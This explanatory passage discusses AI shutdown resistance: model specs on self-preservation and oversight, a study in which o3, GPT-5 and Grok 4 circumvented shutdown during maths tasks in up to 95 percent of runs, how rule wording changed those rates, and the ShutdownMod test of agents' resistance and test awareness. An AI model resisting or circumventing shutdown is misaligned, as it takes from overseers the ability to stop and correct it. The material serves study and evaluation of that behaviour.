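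The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec forbids models from adopting self-preservation or avoiding shutdown as goals of their own. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, gives very high priority to not undermining human oversight, but allows a model to object openly or decline to take part. It grants that a model might be confident that resisting oversight would be right, and might even be correct, but says the model should still not resist, because people don't have the same evidence and need to be able to trust it. This rule directly addresses the problem of a machine that is confident but mistaken, without requiring the model to doubt its values.

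Ranking aims in a document doesn't guarantee that the trained model will rank them the same way. Nayebi points out that common training methods combine all the developer's aims into a single learned score, so nothing ensures that obedience will outweigh the task when they conflict.

Experiments on models from 2025 show that the wording of a rule can strongly affect whether a model allows itself to be shut down. Thorstad reviews a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown between 88 and 95 percent of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction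 reduced its rate to 2 percent. Most models were also more likely to resist when the instruction was in the system prompt, which models are supposed to put first, than when it was in the user's message.

Thorstad considers this weak evidence that models would resist in a catastrophe. The task was harmless, one model accounted for most of the remaining resistance, and researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. That is a fair reading of the danger in these tests, but people would rely on a rule about shutdown most when something had already gone wrong, and they might not have time to find the right wording.

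*ShutdownMod* (2026) offers a way to test such rules in more realistic settings. It inserts a shutdown request partway through records of agents working on ordinary tasks, then lets the agent check that the request is genuine before deciding whether to stop. Developers can use these tests to compare models and look for resistance before release. The paper also examines the reasons agents give for carrying on, such as putting the task first, and how easily they can tell that they are being tested.
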